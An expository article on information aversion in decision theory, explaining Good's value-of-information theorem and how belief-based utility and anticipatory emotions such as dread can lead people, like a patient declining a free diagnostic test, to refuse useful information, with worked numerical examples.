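# Belief-based utility and anticipatory emotion as sources of information aversion

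## Why is free information normally worth having?

Information aversion is a preference for staying uninformed, leaving aside any practical use the information would have. Someone at risk of an inherited disease who turns down a free and accurate test may have this preference. One explanation, developed mainly by economists, is belief-based utility, which depends on what an agent believes as well as on what happens. It usually comes from anticipatory emotion, a feeling such as hope, dread or anxiety that the agent has before learning an uncertain outcome. Someone who dreads an illness for twenty years is worse off during those years even if the illness never comes.

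Standard decision theory does not account for information aversion. By the statistician I. J. Good's theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by receiving free information before it decides. Information is free in this sense if it costs nothing to obtain and leaves the utility of every outcome unchanged. The theorem does not cover agents with belief-based utility, and some of them refuse information that would help them choose.

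### States, acts and expected utility

The usual setting comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarizes. States are the ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control, such as rain or no rain this afternoon. Outcomes are the things the agent ultimately cares about, such as getting wet on a walk. An act settles which outcome follows in each state. The agent has a probability for each state, which measures how strongly she believes in it, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, with the probabilities as weights:

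EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of act a in that state. Savage proved that, given a rich enough set of acts, an agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if maximizing this quantity. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief and need not match any real-world frequency.

Now take a person who has a 0.5 chance of a disease that has not yet shown itself. Future health is worth 1 to her if she is well and 0 if she is ill. She also has to settle on a plan for her life. One plan suits a healthy future and the other suits an ill one, and a plan that fits the true state adds 0.3. That gives four possible outcomes:

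| | She is well | She is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for health | 1.3 | 0 |
| Plan for illness | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If she knows only the 0.5 chance, the plan for health has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.65. The plan for illness also has an expected utility of 0.65 (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3), so she is indifferent between them.

Suppose a clinic offers her a free test that never errs. If the test finds no disease, she plans for health and gets 1.3. If it finds the disease, she plans for illness and gets 0.3. Each result has a chance of 0.5, so before taking the test she expects 0.80, which is 0.15 more than she expects without it. This difference is the test's decision value, the expected gain from choosing better actions once informed. The gain comes entirely from her plan, which is now certain to match her health instead of having a 0.5 chance of matching it. The test cures nothing,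 so her chance of being well is still 0.5.

Her probabilities before the signal are her prior, and those after it are her posterior. She updates by conditionalization, which means that her new probability for a state is her old probability for that state given the signal. An infallible test takes her from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. A test that is right eight times in ten, whether she is well or ill, takes her to 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. She still plans according to the result, but the plan now fits with probability 0.8, so her expected utility is 0.74. The decision value falls to 0.09 but is still positive.

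### The theorem and its proof

Good considered an agent who can either choose an act now or first observe, at no cost, which of several possible signals occurs. If she chooses now, she takes the act with the highest expected utility under her prior. Her prior probability for any state is an average of the posteriors she might come to have, with the chances of the signals as weights, so the value of choosing now is

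maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e)

where e runs over the signals and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a under the posterior that signal e would give her. If she waits, she chooses the best act after seeing the signal, whatever it is, and the value of waiting is

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e)

Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two expressions differ only in the order of maximizing and averaging. If she chooses now, she must pick one act for all signals, whereas if she waits, she can pick an act for each signal. Let a* be the act she would choose now. Whatever signal arrives, a* is still available, so the best act given that signal has at least as high an expected utility as a* does given that signal. This inequality still holds when we average over signals, so the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages, and the theorem follows.

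*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains this step with a table of numbers. Multiplying each utility in the patient's table by the 0.5 chance of its column gives 0.65 and 0 for the plan for health, and 0.50 and 0.15 for the plan for illness. Adding along each row and taking the larger total (here both are 0.65) gives the value of choosing without the test. Taking the larger number in each column and then adding gives 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80, the value of choosing after the test. In a table of any size, with any numbers, the column method gives at least as high a value as the row method.

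Savage thought the result almost obvious. His reason, quoted in Wheeler's *Less is More for Bayesians, Too*, was that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Someone who ignores a signal does exactly as well as if it had never come, so an informed agent has every option that an uninformed one has, and some more.

Information can still be worth nothing. Suppose the patient's prior probability of disease is 0.1 and the test is again right eight times in ten. A positive result raises her probability to about 0.31 and a negative one lowers it to about 0.03. She plans for health in both cases, as she would have done without the test, so its decision value is zero. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the condition for a strict gain, which is that the agent must give positive probability to evidence after which the act she would have chosen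 without the information is no longer a best one.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an informed agent will do better. Pettigrew's example is a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely and is deciding whether to go out. Staying in has a utility of 8 in any weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns, correctly, that it is not raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. She goes out, but it is windy, so she gets 6 instead of 8. Although true evidence misled her, it was sensible to ask about the rain. She had a two-in-three chance of learning that it was dry and going out, with an expected utility of 10, and a one-in-three chance of learning that it was raining and staying in, with a utility of 8. Asking therefore had an expected utility of about 9.3, against 8 for not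 asking.

Good published his proof in 1967 in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on everything known about a horse to one based only on the jockey's name, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that acting on the fuller evidence has the higher expected utility. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already argued this for a series of bets in a 1931 paper, Savage had proved it in his book, and Frank Ramsey had it in a manuscript note from the 1920s, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. In Torsell's reconstruction of Hosiasson's argument, coins of different colours have different known biases. A bettor who sees the colour before each toss can match her bet to the coin, while one who knows only the average bias of the bag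 has to make the same bet every time.

### Why nobody can expect good news on balance

One step of the proof shows that an agent cannot expect a test, on average, to raise or lower her estimate of the probability that she has a disease. Her prior equals the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by the chance of each signal. Multiplying the chance of a signal by the probability of disease given that signal gives the probability of both occurring, and adding these products over all the signals gives the prior probability of disease. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017), which studies the value of information for reproductive success, derives the same identity in proving its own version of the theorem.

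A patient cannot expect a test, on average, to reassure her. Suppose a test catches every case of a disease but also gives a false alarm for one healthy person in four, and her prior probability of disease is 0.5. She has a 0.625 chance of a positive result, which would raise that probability to 0.8, and a 0.375 chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 0. Bad news is more likely, but good news would change her belief more. The average is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5, the same as her prior. If a different test made good news likely and bad news rare, the bad news would have to be correspondingly severe. If she expected to come away more optimistic, she would already have a reason to be more optimistic, and her prior would be wrong by her own standards.

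A patient who updates by conditionalization may think a test will probably raise her probability of disease, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower that probability on average over all the possible results. The test instead spreads her possible beliefs out from her current one, towards 0 and 1. Whether she should welcome this depends on how the value of a belief varies with the belief. By Jensen's inequality, if that value is a convex function of her probability, the test cannot lower its expected value.

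### Jensen's inequality

On a graph of expected utility against the patient's probability of disease, the plan for health is a straight line that falls from 1.3, when she is certain to be well, to 0, when she is certain to be ill. The line for the illness plan falls from 1.0 to 0.3. The lines cross at a probability of 0.5, where both plans have an expected utility of 0.65. She always takes the plan with the higher expected utility, so the value to her of a given belief follows the health line up to that point and the illness line after it.

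A path of this kind is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it (a chord) never passes below it, whereas a concave function never passes below its chords. The chord joining the two ends of the patient's path, at heights 1.3 and 0.3, has a height of 0.80 at probability 0.5, where the path is at 0.65. The difference of 0.15 is the value of the infallible test. A less accurate test gives a shorter chord, from probability 0.2 to probability 0.8, with a height of 0.74 at probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.09. Ramsey's note contains a similar diagram with a smooth curve in place of the bent line, and the gain from finding something out is the vertical distance between the curve and the chord.

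By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average, and the inequality reverses for a concave function. For example, two equally likely numbers, 0 and 1, have an average of 0.5. Squaring is convex, and the squares of 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is more than the square of 0.5, 0.25. Taking the square root is concave, and the square roots of 0 and 1 also average 0.5, which is less than the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Spreading numbers out around the same average therefore raises the average value of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one.

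Good's theorem then needs only two facts: posteriors average back to the prior, and the value of acting well on a belief is a convex function of the belief. The convexity holds in every decision of this kind, not just the patient's. Plotted against belief, each act's expected utility is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two states), and the value of acting well is the highest of these at each point, which never bends downwards. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem corresponds to a convex function of belief, and that every convex function of belief corresponds to some decision problem. So if a person's value for a belief is not convex, no ordinary decision problem can account for it, and something besides the belief's usefulness must be entering her utility.

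Skyrms used this form of the argument to find out how little the theorem requires. Waiting is worth at least as much as choosing at once, as long as the agent regards the coming change in her beliefs as a genuine learning experience, meaning that her present probabilities are the averages of those she may end up with. This holds even if she learns nothing for certain, as when a glimpse only makes some proposition more probable, or if she observes nothing and just thinks about the problem for an hour.

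### What the proof takes for granted

The result requires that the agent maximize expected utility and be sure that she will still do so after the signal arrives. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then chooses the worst act available. If she knows this about herself, she has good reason to stay ignorant. The result can also fail outside expected-utility theory. Some decision theorists allow an agent to hold a set of probability functions where her evidence is thin, and to rank acts by their lowest expected value across the set. For such an agent, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that a free signal cannot have negative value if she may keep to a policy that disregards it. The value can be negative if she has to act on what she learns, so Savage's remark about being free to ignore the observation matters here.

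The agent also has to update by conditionalization, on signals of the right kind. According to Pettigrew, whatever she learns must be true, and in every state exactly one of the things she might have learned must be true. Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample with overlapping signals in *Don't Look Now*. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions. A glance fixes its position only to within one step, so when the hand is at 53 the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she comes to think an even number more likely, though the hand is at an odd one. When the hand is at an even number, she comes to think an odd number more likely. If someone offers a bet on each, at 60 cents for a prize of a dollar, she will buy the losing bet every time she looks, and she knows this in advance. Ahmed and Salow admit that perception may not work like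 this, but they argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on how perception works. The patient doesn't face this problem, because her test result is either positive or negative and she can tell which.

The theorem requires that acts and observations not affect the states. Skyrms recalls a film scene in which Lou Costello tests whether a match is dry by striking it, which shows that it was dry but uses it up. In games, the interference comes through other players. Wheeler retells an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne in which two players do not know which of two equally likely situations they are in, and each can count on a payoff of 2. If one of them learns the situation, and the other knows that she has learned it, he changes his move to protect himself, and she ends up with at most 1.5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists the independence of states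 from acts among the theorem's conditions, and identifies games as the setting where it fails. This problem does not arise with a medical test that nobody else hears about.

The remaining assumption is that an outcome has the same utility whether or not the agent has received the signal. Belief-based utility violates it. Schwarz states the assumption in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* as an equation, which in the notation used here is u(a, s, e) = u(a, s). Once the act and the state are fixed, the signal does not change the utility. In his counterexample, adapted from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more because of the suspense. Someone offers to tell her the plot before she chooses. If she accepts, she will know who the villain is, the novel will be worth less to her, and she will choose the biography.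 She does better to refuse, and refusing is not an error of reasoning.

The patient's calculation depended on the same equation. It used one table for both cases, so being ill after planning for illness was worth 0.3 whether she had planned on a guess or because of a test result. If learning that the illness was coming would make her spend the years before it in dread, the figure for the informed case has to be lower. If a clear result would let her live without worry, the 1.3 has to be higher. Comparing 0.80 with 0.65 then no longer settles what she should do. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to exclude anything the agent herself counts as a cost, so on their reading a test she dreads is arguably not free.

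## How can a belief carry utility of its own?

In the patient's table, each figure belonged to a plan and a state of health, and her beliefs only supplied the weights for averaging the figures. To account for her dread, a theory must also give utility to the belief itself. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, did so by counting states of mind, such as a few years of calm or anxiety, as prizes alongside money and health. Their model combines two earlier lines of work, one on the pleasure and pain of looking ahead and the other on people who care about when they learn a gamble's outcome.

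### Savouring and dread

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham counted pleasures and pains of anticipation among the ingredients of utility. In *Brief Account of a General Mathematical Theory of Political Economy*, an 1862 paper for the British Association, the English economist William Stanley Jevons tried to base economics on quantities of pleasure and pain. He wrote that every expected pleasure or pain "affects us with similar feelings in the present time", and that the feeling is weaker the less certain and the more remote the event is. He thought that this complicated the theory without altering the rest of it. Later economists, following Irving Fisher and Paul Samuelson, assumed that utility depends only on current events. *Memory and anticipation*, an Oxford working paper, compares the two traditions by adding past and expected future income to an estimate of people's well-being in China, and its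 results favour the older one.

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, brought the idea back. He called the pleasure of awaiting something good savouring and the pain of awaiting something bad dread. He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid outcomes that would occur either immediately or after delays of up to ten years. The outcomes included a kiss from a film star of their choice and a non-lethal electric shock. The standard theory discounts future outcomes, so it predicts that people want good things soon and bad things late. But the students would pay more for a kiss three days away than for an immediate one, and much more to avoid a shock in one or ten years than to avoid one now. For sums of money, their answers fit the standard theory.

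These were hypothetical answers from a small group, though Loewenstein cited earlier experiments with real shocks that gave similar results. He also asked 37 people how much they would need to be paid immediately to clean a hundred hamster cages. The average was $30 for doing the job in the coming week and $37 for doing it a year later. Only two people asked for less to do it later.

His model takes a single event that begins at time T, lasts for a period L and gives a constant utility U while it lasts. At any earlier time t, the person already gets utility from looking forward to it:

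anticipation at t = (α/δ) · U · e^(−δ(T−t)) · (1 − e^(−δL))

Here α measures how vividly she can imagine the event, and δ is the rate at which the feeling fades with distance from it. The feeling is stronger for longer and more intense events, and it grows faster and faster as the day approaches. She also discounts all future utility, from whatever source, at an ordinary rate r, which Loewenstein assumes to be lower than δ. Postponing a pleasure gives her longer to savour it but pushes the pleasure itself further away. A short postponement is worthwhile if

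(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

For a very brief pleasure, this condition reduces to α > r. For one that lasts indefinitely, it becomes α > δ, which is harder to meet. The model therefore predicts that people will put off short, vivid pleasures and get short, vivid pains over with. When Loewenstein offered a choice between dinner at a fancy French restaurant this weekend and the same dinner next weekend, 84 per cent chose to wait.

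Savouring also requires the person to believe that the event will happen. Loewenstein noticed that someone who has put off a treat to savour it has the same reason to put it off again when the day comes, as children do with Hallowe'en sweets until the sweets go stale. One limit on this delay is that a person who has already broken her plan may not believe the new date, in which case she cannot look forward to it.

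However, the model describes choice "under conditions of certainty". The person awaiting the kiss knows that it is coming and when, so she has nothing to find out. To explain whether the patient takes her test, a theory also has to specify how the feeling changes as the event becomes more or less probable. Jevons remarked that the feeling shrinks in some proportion to the uncertainty, but he left the exact relationship open, and the patient's choice turns out to depend on it.

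### Finding out early or late

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for a person who distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. These temporal lotteries can be drawn as trees in which each fork has a date. If the patient takes the test, her tree forks into "well" and "ill" at the clinic, whereas if she declines, it forks only when the disease shows itself or fails to. Both trees end in good health with probability 0.5. Leaving aside the plan she makes, a utility function defined only on final outcomes gives them the same value, so it cannot represent a preference between knowing now and knowing later.

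Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, illustrate why a person might have such a preference. In one example, someone takes up a business opportunity today that will bring either a gain or a loss at time 10, and she will learn which at a known earlier time. If she learns at time 1, she has nine periods in which to borrow against the gain or gradually cut her spending before the loss. These advantages are part of decision value and favour early news. By contrast, a two-dollar lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars returns one dollar on average. Its main benefit may be the hope of winning, in which case a late draw makes it more attractive. A ticket-holder who refuses to learn the result early gives up no information that she could have acted on.

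### States of mind as prizes

Caplin and Leahy count this sort of hope as part of the prize. In the first of their model's two periods, a person receives an outcome z and holds a lottery ℓ over what will happen in the second. The pair (z, ℓ) includes everything in her situation that could affect how she feels while she waits, and a function φ maps each pair to a state of mind. For the patient, ℓ is her 0.5 chance of being well, and φ gives her mood as she awaits the outcome.

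The next step gives utility to the state of mind. In the second period the uncertainty has gone, so her state of mind depends only on the outcome x, and the utility of the second period can be written as a function of x. The value of holding the pair is

V(z, ℓ) = u₁(φ(z, ℓ)) + E[u₂(x)]

where u₁ is the utility of the first period's state of mind, u₂ is the utility of the outcome, and E is the average over the pending lottery. The lottery therefore counts twice, once for how it feels to hold it and once for what it eventually delivers. Standard theory is the special case in which φ ignores ℓ.

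A signal in the first period determines which pair she will hold. Before it arrives, she values the whole temporal lottery at the average of V over the possible pairs, weighted by the probabilities of the signals, and she compares such lotteries as any expected-utility maximizer compares gambles. If she takes the test, she has a 0.5 chance of living with the certainty that she is healthy and a 0.5 chance of living with the certainty that she is ill. If she doesn't take it, she lives with a 0.5 chance of illness.

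She chooses between options but not φ, and she cannot decide to feel calm about a given lottery. Pope and Selten describe the model as having two layers, in which emotional states emerge automatically and the person takes this into account when maximizing expected utility. In his lecture slides on this work, *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) compares φ to a production function, which relates a factory's inputs to its output.

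Some economists objected to including φ in a theory of choice because market data do not show states of mind. In *Anticipatory Utility*, a short account of his own papers, Caplin recalls that many theorists thought it "against the rules" to model forces such as fear, whose effect on ordinary choices is indirect. He replied that the same rule would forbid modelling utility and beliefs, which economists do not observe directly either. This is a fair answer to a ban on unobservable quantities, but economists still need some way to determine φ, because with no restrictions on its shape the model fits almost any attitude to information.

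### The patient's choice with her feelings counted

Suppose that while the patient waits, the utility of her state of mind is the square root of p, her probability of being well. Certainty of health is then worth 1 to her during the wait, and certainty of illness is worth 0. The function is concave, so the same rise in p adds more utility when p is low. A rise from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5, while a rise from 0.75 to 1 adds only about 0.13. Her future health and the plan that fits it keep their earlier values of 1 and 0.3.

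| | Utility of her belief | Expected future health | Expected value of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She declines the test | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.357 |
| She takes the test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.300 |

Without the test she lives with p = 0.5, which gives her a belief utility of √0.5, or about 0.707. With the test she has an equal chance of living with p = 1 or p = 0, which give her 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Her expected health is the same in both rows because the test doesn't cure anything. The test raises the value of her plan by 0.15 but lowers her belief utility by 0.207, so she declines it.

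She loses because bad news would lower her utility more than good news would raise it, even though she judges the test correctly and considers both results equally likely. In terms of the earlier graph, the chord joining the two ends of the square-root curve runs below the curve, by 0.207 at the middle, whereas the chord for her plans ran above the bent line by 0.15. Jensen's inequality applies to both curves, in opposite directions. Because she chooses only once, her refusal does not depend on the time inconsistency that Caplin and Leahy show anticipatory feelings may also produce.

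Her refusal depends on how much the fitting plan is worth. If it is worth b instead of 0.3, an infallible test improves her plan by b/2, and the emotional loss is still 0.207. She is indifferent when b is about 0.414, and above that she takes the test despite the dread. If an early diagnosis allowed effective treatment, b might be far higher, and she would take the test with the same emotional make-up.

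The same patient would also accept a less accurate test. A test that is right eight times in ten leaves her at p = 0.8 or p = 0.2. The square roots of these are 0.894 and 0.447, with an average of 0.671, so the test lowers her belief utility by only 0.036. It improves her plan by 0.09, and her total rises to 1.411, higher than with either no test or a perfect one. Most of the emotional damage from the perfect test comes from the last step down to zero, where the square-root curve is steepest. After a bad result from the weaker test, she still has one chance in five of being well, which gives her considerable comfort. A person with concave belief utility may therefore still accept some useful signals.

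### Linear and convex belief utility

If the utility of her belief equals p, the belief is worth 0.5 without the test. With the test it is worth 1 or 0 with equal chances, which also averages 0.5. Her total utility is 1.15 without the test and 1.30 with it, and the difference of 0.15 is the test's decision value under Good's theorem. If hope and dread mattered a hundred times as much to her, the belief would be worth an average of 50 in both cases, and the difference would still be 0.15. Any linear function of p has the same average before and after a signal, because the average posterior equals the prior. If Jevons's feelings weakened in exact proportion to uncertainty, he would have been right, as far as information goes, that foresight complicates the theory without altering it.

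With convex belief utility, say the square of p, the person welcomes news even when she can do nothing with it. If p is 0.5, her belief gives her 0.25 units of utility without the test and 0.5 on average with it. Even if no plan depends on her health, so that the test's decision value is zero, she would give up as much as 0.25 units of utility to have it, whereas a standard agent would give up nothing. Caplin wants the theory to cover feelings such as curiosity and the love of suspense as well as anxiety and dread.

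Some anxiety also makes people want news. Suppose a patient finds uncertainty itself hard to bear, and her belief utility is −p(1 − p). It is zero when she is sure of either outcome and lowest, at −0.25, when she thinks them equally likely. This function equals p² − p, so it differs from the previous one only by a linear term, which has no effect on the value of information. She would therefore pay exactly as much for a useless test as the curious patient would. Knowing that a person is anxious about her health is thus not enough to predict whether she will avoid the clinic. She tends to stay away if her worst state is knowing that she will be ill and a modest hope comforts her, but she goes if the waiting troubles her more than the possible answer.

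Caplin thinks the concave shape is the natural one for medical cases, because people "can live with average beliefs, not with bad truths". *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) lends this some indirect support. Its estimates from survey data indicate that the displeasure of anticipating a loss outweighs the pleasure of anticipating an equal gain. Someone with this asymmetry who starts from a neutral expectation would therefore feel worse, on average, after learning which of the two is coming. The estimates concern losses and gains in general, though, so applying them to medical tests is an inference.

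Concave belief utility is easier to identify from people's choices than convex belief utility. A patient who pays for an apparently useless test may have a private use for the result, but no private use could explain why she refuses a free test. An observer still has to rule out other reasons for refusing, such as the trip to the clinic or an insurer's reaction.

Caplin acknowledges that φ is hard to measure. He suggests self-reports of mood, physiological measures and eye tracking as possible evidence, but calls such data challenging to use. Evidence beyond choices is needed because the explanation is otherwise circular. If the only evidence for a concave curve is that the patient declined the test, the curve cannot also explain why she declined it.

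### What the axioms keep and what they restrict

The model keeps the main axiom of expected-utility theory, substitution. Ordinarily, this means that if a person prefers one prize to another, she also prefers a lottery with the better prize to the same lottery with the worse one in its place. Caplin and Leahy apply the axiom to states of mind. If she would rather be hopeful than fearful, she would rather have a 0.3 chance of being hopeful than a 0.3 chance of being fearful, whatever happens the other 0.7 of the time. The axiom allows the tested patient's value to be the plain average of 1 and 0. It applies to the chances of ending up in each state of mind and doesn't restrict how her state of mind varies with the lottery still pending, so u₁(φ) can be a curve while the average over signals remains linear.

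Under the axiom, the utility of a state of mind cannot depend on what other states of mind the person might have been in. A patient who has just received a clear result may feel better than one who never doubted her health, because she knows what she has escaped. Both face the same pending lottery, so φ puts them in the same state of mind, and the model leaves out the first patient's relief. The model could include it by letting the state of mind depend on her earlier beliefs, but that requires describing her situation with more than the pair (z, ℓ).

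Substitution also requires preferences over situations that nobody who updates correctly could expect to be in. In Caplin's simplified version of the model, a prize is a belief together with the outcome that actually follows, such as "thinks health and illness equally likely, and turns out to be healthy". One of his lotteries has a person believe her chance of being healthy is 0.5 when she turns out to be healthy nine times in ten. No honest test could put her in that position, because her beliefs would then be wrong by her own standards, though Caplin notes that it may be possible in strategic settings, where other people are involved. He treats her preferences about it as thought experiments in the spirit of Savage, who also relied on acts that nobody could perform.

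A different axiom lets V be the sum of a term for the first period and a term for the second. Pope and Selten trace it to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn and call it the marginal distribution axiom. Under it, a person's preference between two lotteries over pairs of emotional states depends only on the chances of each state in each period, not on how the states are paired. Suppose one lottery makes her equally likely to hope and then be well or to dread and then be ill, while the other makes her equally likely to hope and then be ill or to dread and then be well. Both give a 0.5 chance of hope and a 0.5 chance of health, so the axiom makes her indifferent. Many people would not be indifferent, since some would choose the second to be sure of something good and others would avoid it because they could not stand to be disappointed after hoping. Pope and Selten say the axiom is by no means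 obvious and note that Fishburn had explained this himself.

Giving up this axiom opens another route to information aversion. In one of Caplin's examples, the disease is incurable and begins in ten years. If the person turns out well, her utility is αp + (1 − α), where α is now the weight of her earlier belief relative to her actual health. If she turns out ill, her utility is βp, because it was at least better to have lived in hope. Averaging the two with probabilities p and 1 − p gives

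K(p) = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p

This is concave if β is greater than α, meaning that hope is worth more to people who will fall ill than to people who will stay well. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, a person with an even chance of falling ill gets a value of 0.6 if she stays ignorant and an average of 0.5 if she learns the truth. If the weights are equal, the squared term disappears and she is indifferent to useless news. Caplin regards equal weights as the natural assumption within psychological expected utility, since they keep the utilities of the two periods separate. Any concavity must then come from anticipatory utility itself, as it does with the patient's square root. A person's choices about tests reveal only the overall curve K, so they cannot show whether hope matters more to people who will fall ill or has diminishing returns for everyone.

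Adding utilities across states of mind is less restrictive than adding them across events. Loewenstein offered the French dinner again, this time with a lobster dinner fixed for the weekend after next in either case. Now 57 per cent preferred to have the French dinner this weekend, whereas most had previously chosen to wait. If utility were a sum over dinners, the lobster would add the same amount to both options and could not affect the choice. His explanation is that the prospect of lobster already makes next weekend more enjoyable, so a treat does more good this weekend, which is duller. Caplin and Leahy's framework can accommodate this, because the coming lobster dinner helps determine the diner's state of mind in the earlier period.

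Pope and Selten raise a more technical objection to theories of this family, directed at Kreps and Porteus. They argue that the date on which a person learns an outcome should matter less and less as the outcome approaches certainty, and not at all once it is certain. But if, for each date, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, the date can never matter, because it cannot affect the utility of any certain outcome and so cannot affect the average. They conclude that these theories must abandon the averaging.

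This argument does not apply to the patient's belief utility, whether or not it succeeds against its original target. Leaving aside her health and her plan, learning the truth at once is worth p to her on average, and waiting is worth the square root of p. The difference is 0.207 when p is 0.5, about 0.005 when p is 0.99, and zero when she is certain. Timing therefore matters to her when she is uncertain and stops mattering as she nears certainty, as Pope and Selten think it should. The averaging they object to applies when she learns at once, but the value of waiting is not an average, because a pending lottery produces a single state of mind and φ can be nonlinear in p.

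### The anxious saver

Caplin and Leahy illustrated the possible effects on markets with an example from portfolio theory, the study of how people divide savings between assets. Suppose a saver is equally likely to end up with 64 or 144 from her shares, an average of 104, and her utility is the square root of her final wealth. The shares give her an expected utility of (8 + 12)/2 = 10, the same as a safe 100, so she would give up as much as 4 on average to avoid the risk. This is ordinary risk aversion, which comes from the curve that relates wealth to utility in the second period and is the same whether she learns the result early or late.

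Suppose that she also worries while she holds the shares, which lowers her utility by 0.2. Holding them is now worth 9.8, the same as a safe 96, and she gives up about 8 to be rid of them. She gives up the extra 4 to avoid the anxiety of waiting. She suffers this anxiety even if the shares do well. It would disappear if she learned the result as soon as she bought them, but her risk aversion would remain. If many savers feel this way, the price of shares has to fall until the average return makes up for the worry as well as the risk. Caplin raises the question of whether living with uncertainty explains the equity premium, the extra average return that shares have earned over safe assets. The example shows only that anxiety pushes prices in the right direction. How much of the premium it accounts for depends on how strong the worry is, which is hard to tell apart from strong risk aversion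 by looking only at a saver's portfolio.

The saver's anxiety comes from the spread of possible outcomes, so her belief utility is convex, and she would give up as much as 0.2 units of utility to learn early about a result she can't change. A saver whose hope for a comfortable retirement has the same square-root form as the patient's would rather leave the envelope from the pension fund unopened.

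## When does fear of bad news outweigh the use of knowing?

The patient with the square-root belief utility refused an infallible test because the plan it would have improved was not worth enough to her. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) uses a general model of such patients to identify which medical situations lead to refusal. One result, contrary to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, is that fear in the model keeps patients away from the doctor when the possible news is grave and almost never when it is minor.

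### The condition for refusing a diagnosis

In the first of two periods, the patient decides whether to learn her diagnosis, s, at no cost. She then has a treatment, t, and her health in the second period is

s − l(s, t)

Here s is the best health that her condition allows, and the loss l(s, t) is the health she gives up if the treatment does not fit the diagnosis. Treatments are labeled so that the right one for each diagnosis is t = s, which has a loss of zero. If a woman finds a lump in her breast, s depends on whether it is malignant, and t might be a mastectomy, smaller surgery or nothing. A malignant lump lowers s, so even the best treatment leaves her worse off than she would be with a benign one.

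Her utility in the first period comes from looking ahead and equals u(h), where h is the health she expects given what she knows, and u rises with h. Kőszegi adds no separate term for her actual later health because u can already include her concern for it. For example, if she would get √h from anticipation and h from health itself, u(h) is √h + h.

If she does not learn s, she has the treatment with the smallest expected loss, t*. Her utility is then u(E[s − l(s, t*)]), where E is the average over the diagnoses she thinks possible. If she learns s, she has the treatment that fits, loses nothing and gets u(s), which is worth E[u(s)] to her before she knows the result. She refuses if u(E[s − l(s, t*)]) is greater than E[u(s)]. Subtracting each of these from u(E[s]) gives the condition for refusal:

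u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)])

The term u(E[s]) is the utility she would have if she could get the right treatment without hearing the diagnosis. The left side is therefore the emotional loss from hearing it when she gets the right treatment either way. By Jensen's inequality, this loss is positive if u is concave, zero if u is linear and negative if u is convex. The right side is the loss from having a treatment that may not fit, which makes her expect worse health and so feel worse now. This second loss is never negative, so a patient whose u is linear or convex always learns her diagnosis, as one would expect from Good's theorem.

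Many patients may be on a concave part of u. A patient with plenty of chances to learn about her health keeps taking them while u is convex around her current belief, because news then raises her utility on average. By the time she stops, she has probably reached a concave part.

### Why minor news is easier to hear

Suppose that u is the square root and that a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis lowers health by 0.2|s − t|. The patient's best attainable health is 0.45 or 0.55, with equal probability. If she learns which, her expected utility is the average of √0.45 and √0.55, which is 0.706. If she stays ignorant, any treatment between 0.45 and 0.55 misses by 0.05 on average, which lowers her health by 0.01. Her expected health is then 0.49, whose square root is 0.700, so she chooses to learn.

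The result changes as the two diagnoses move apart:

| Possible health | Utility if she learns | Utility if she stays ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.648 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The patient chooses to learn her diagnosis until the possible diagnoses lie about 0.35 on either side of 0.5. Beyond that distance she chooses not to know, even though knowing would do her health more good than in any of the milder cases.

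This is because the two sides of the condition grow at different rates with the spread, which is the distance of each diagnosis from 0.5. When the spread is small, the loss from an ill-fitting treatment is roughly 0.14 times the spread, while the emotional harm from the news is roughly 0.35 times the square of the spread. At a spread of 0.05, they are about 0.007 and 0.001. Doubling the spread doubles the loss from an ill-fitting treatment but quadruples the emotional harm, so the emotional harm eventually becomes larger.

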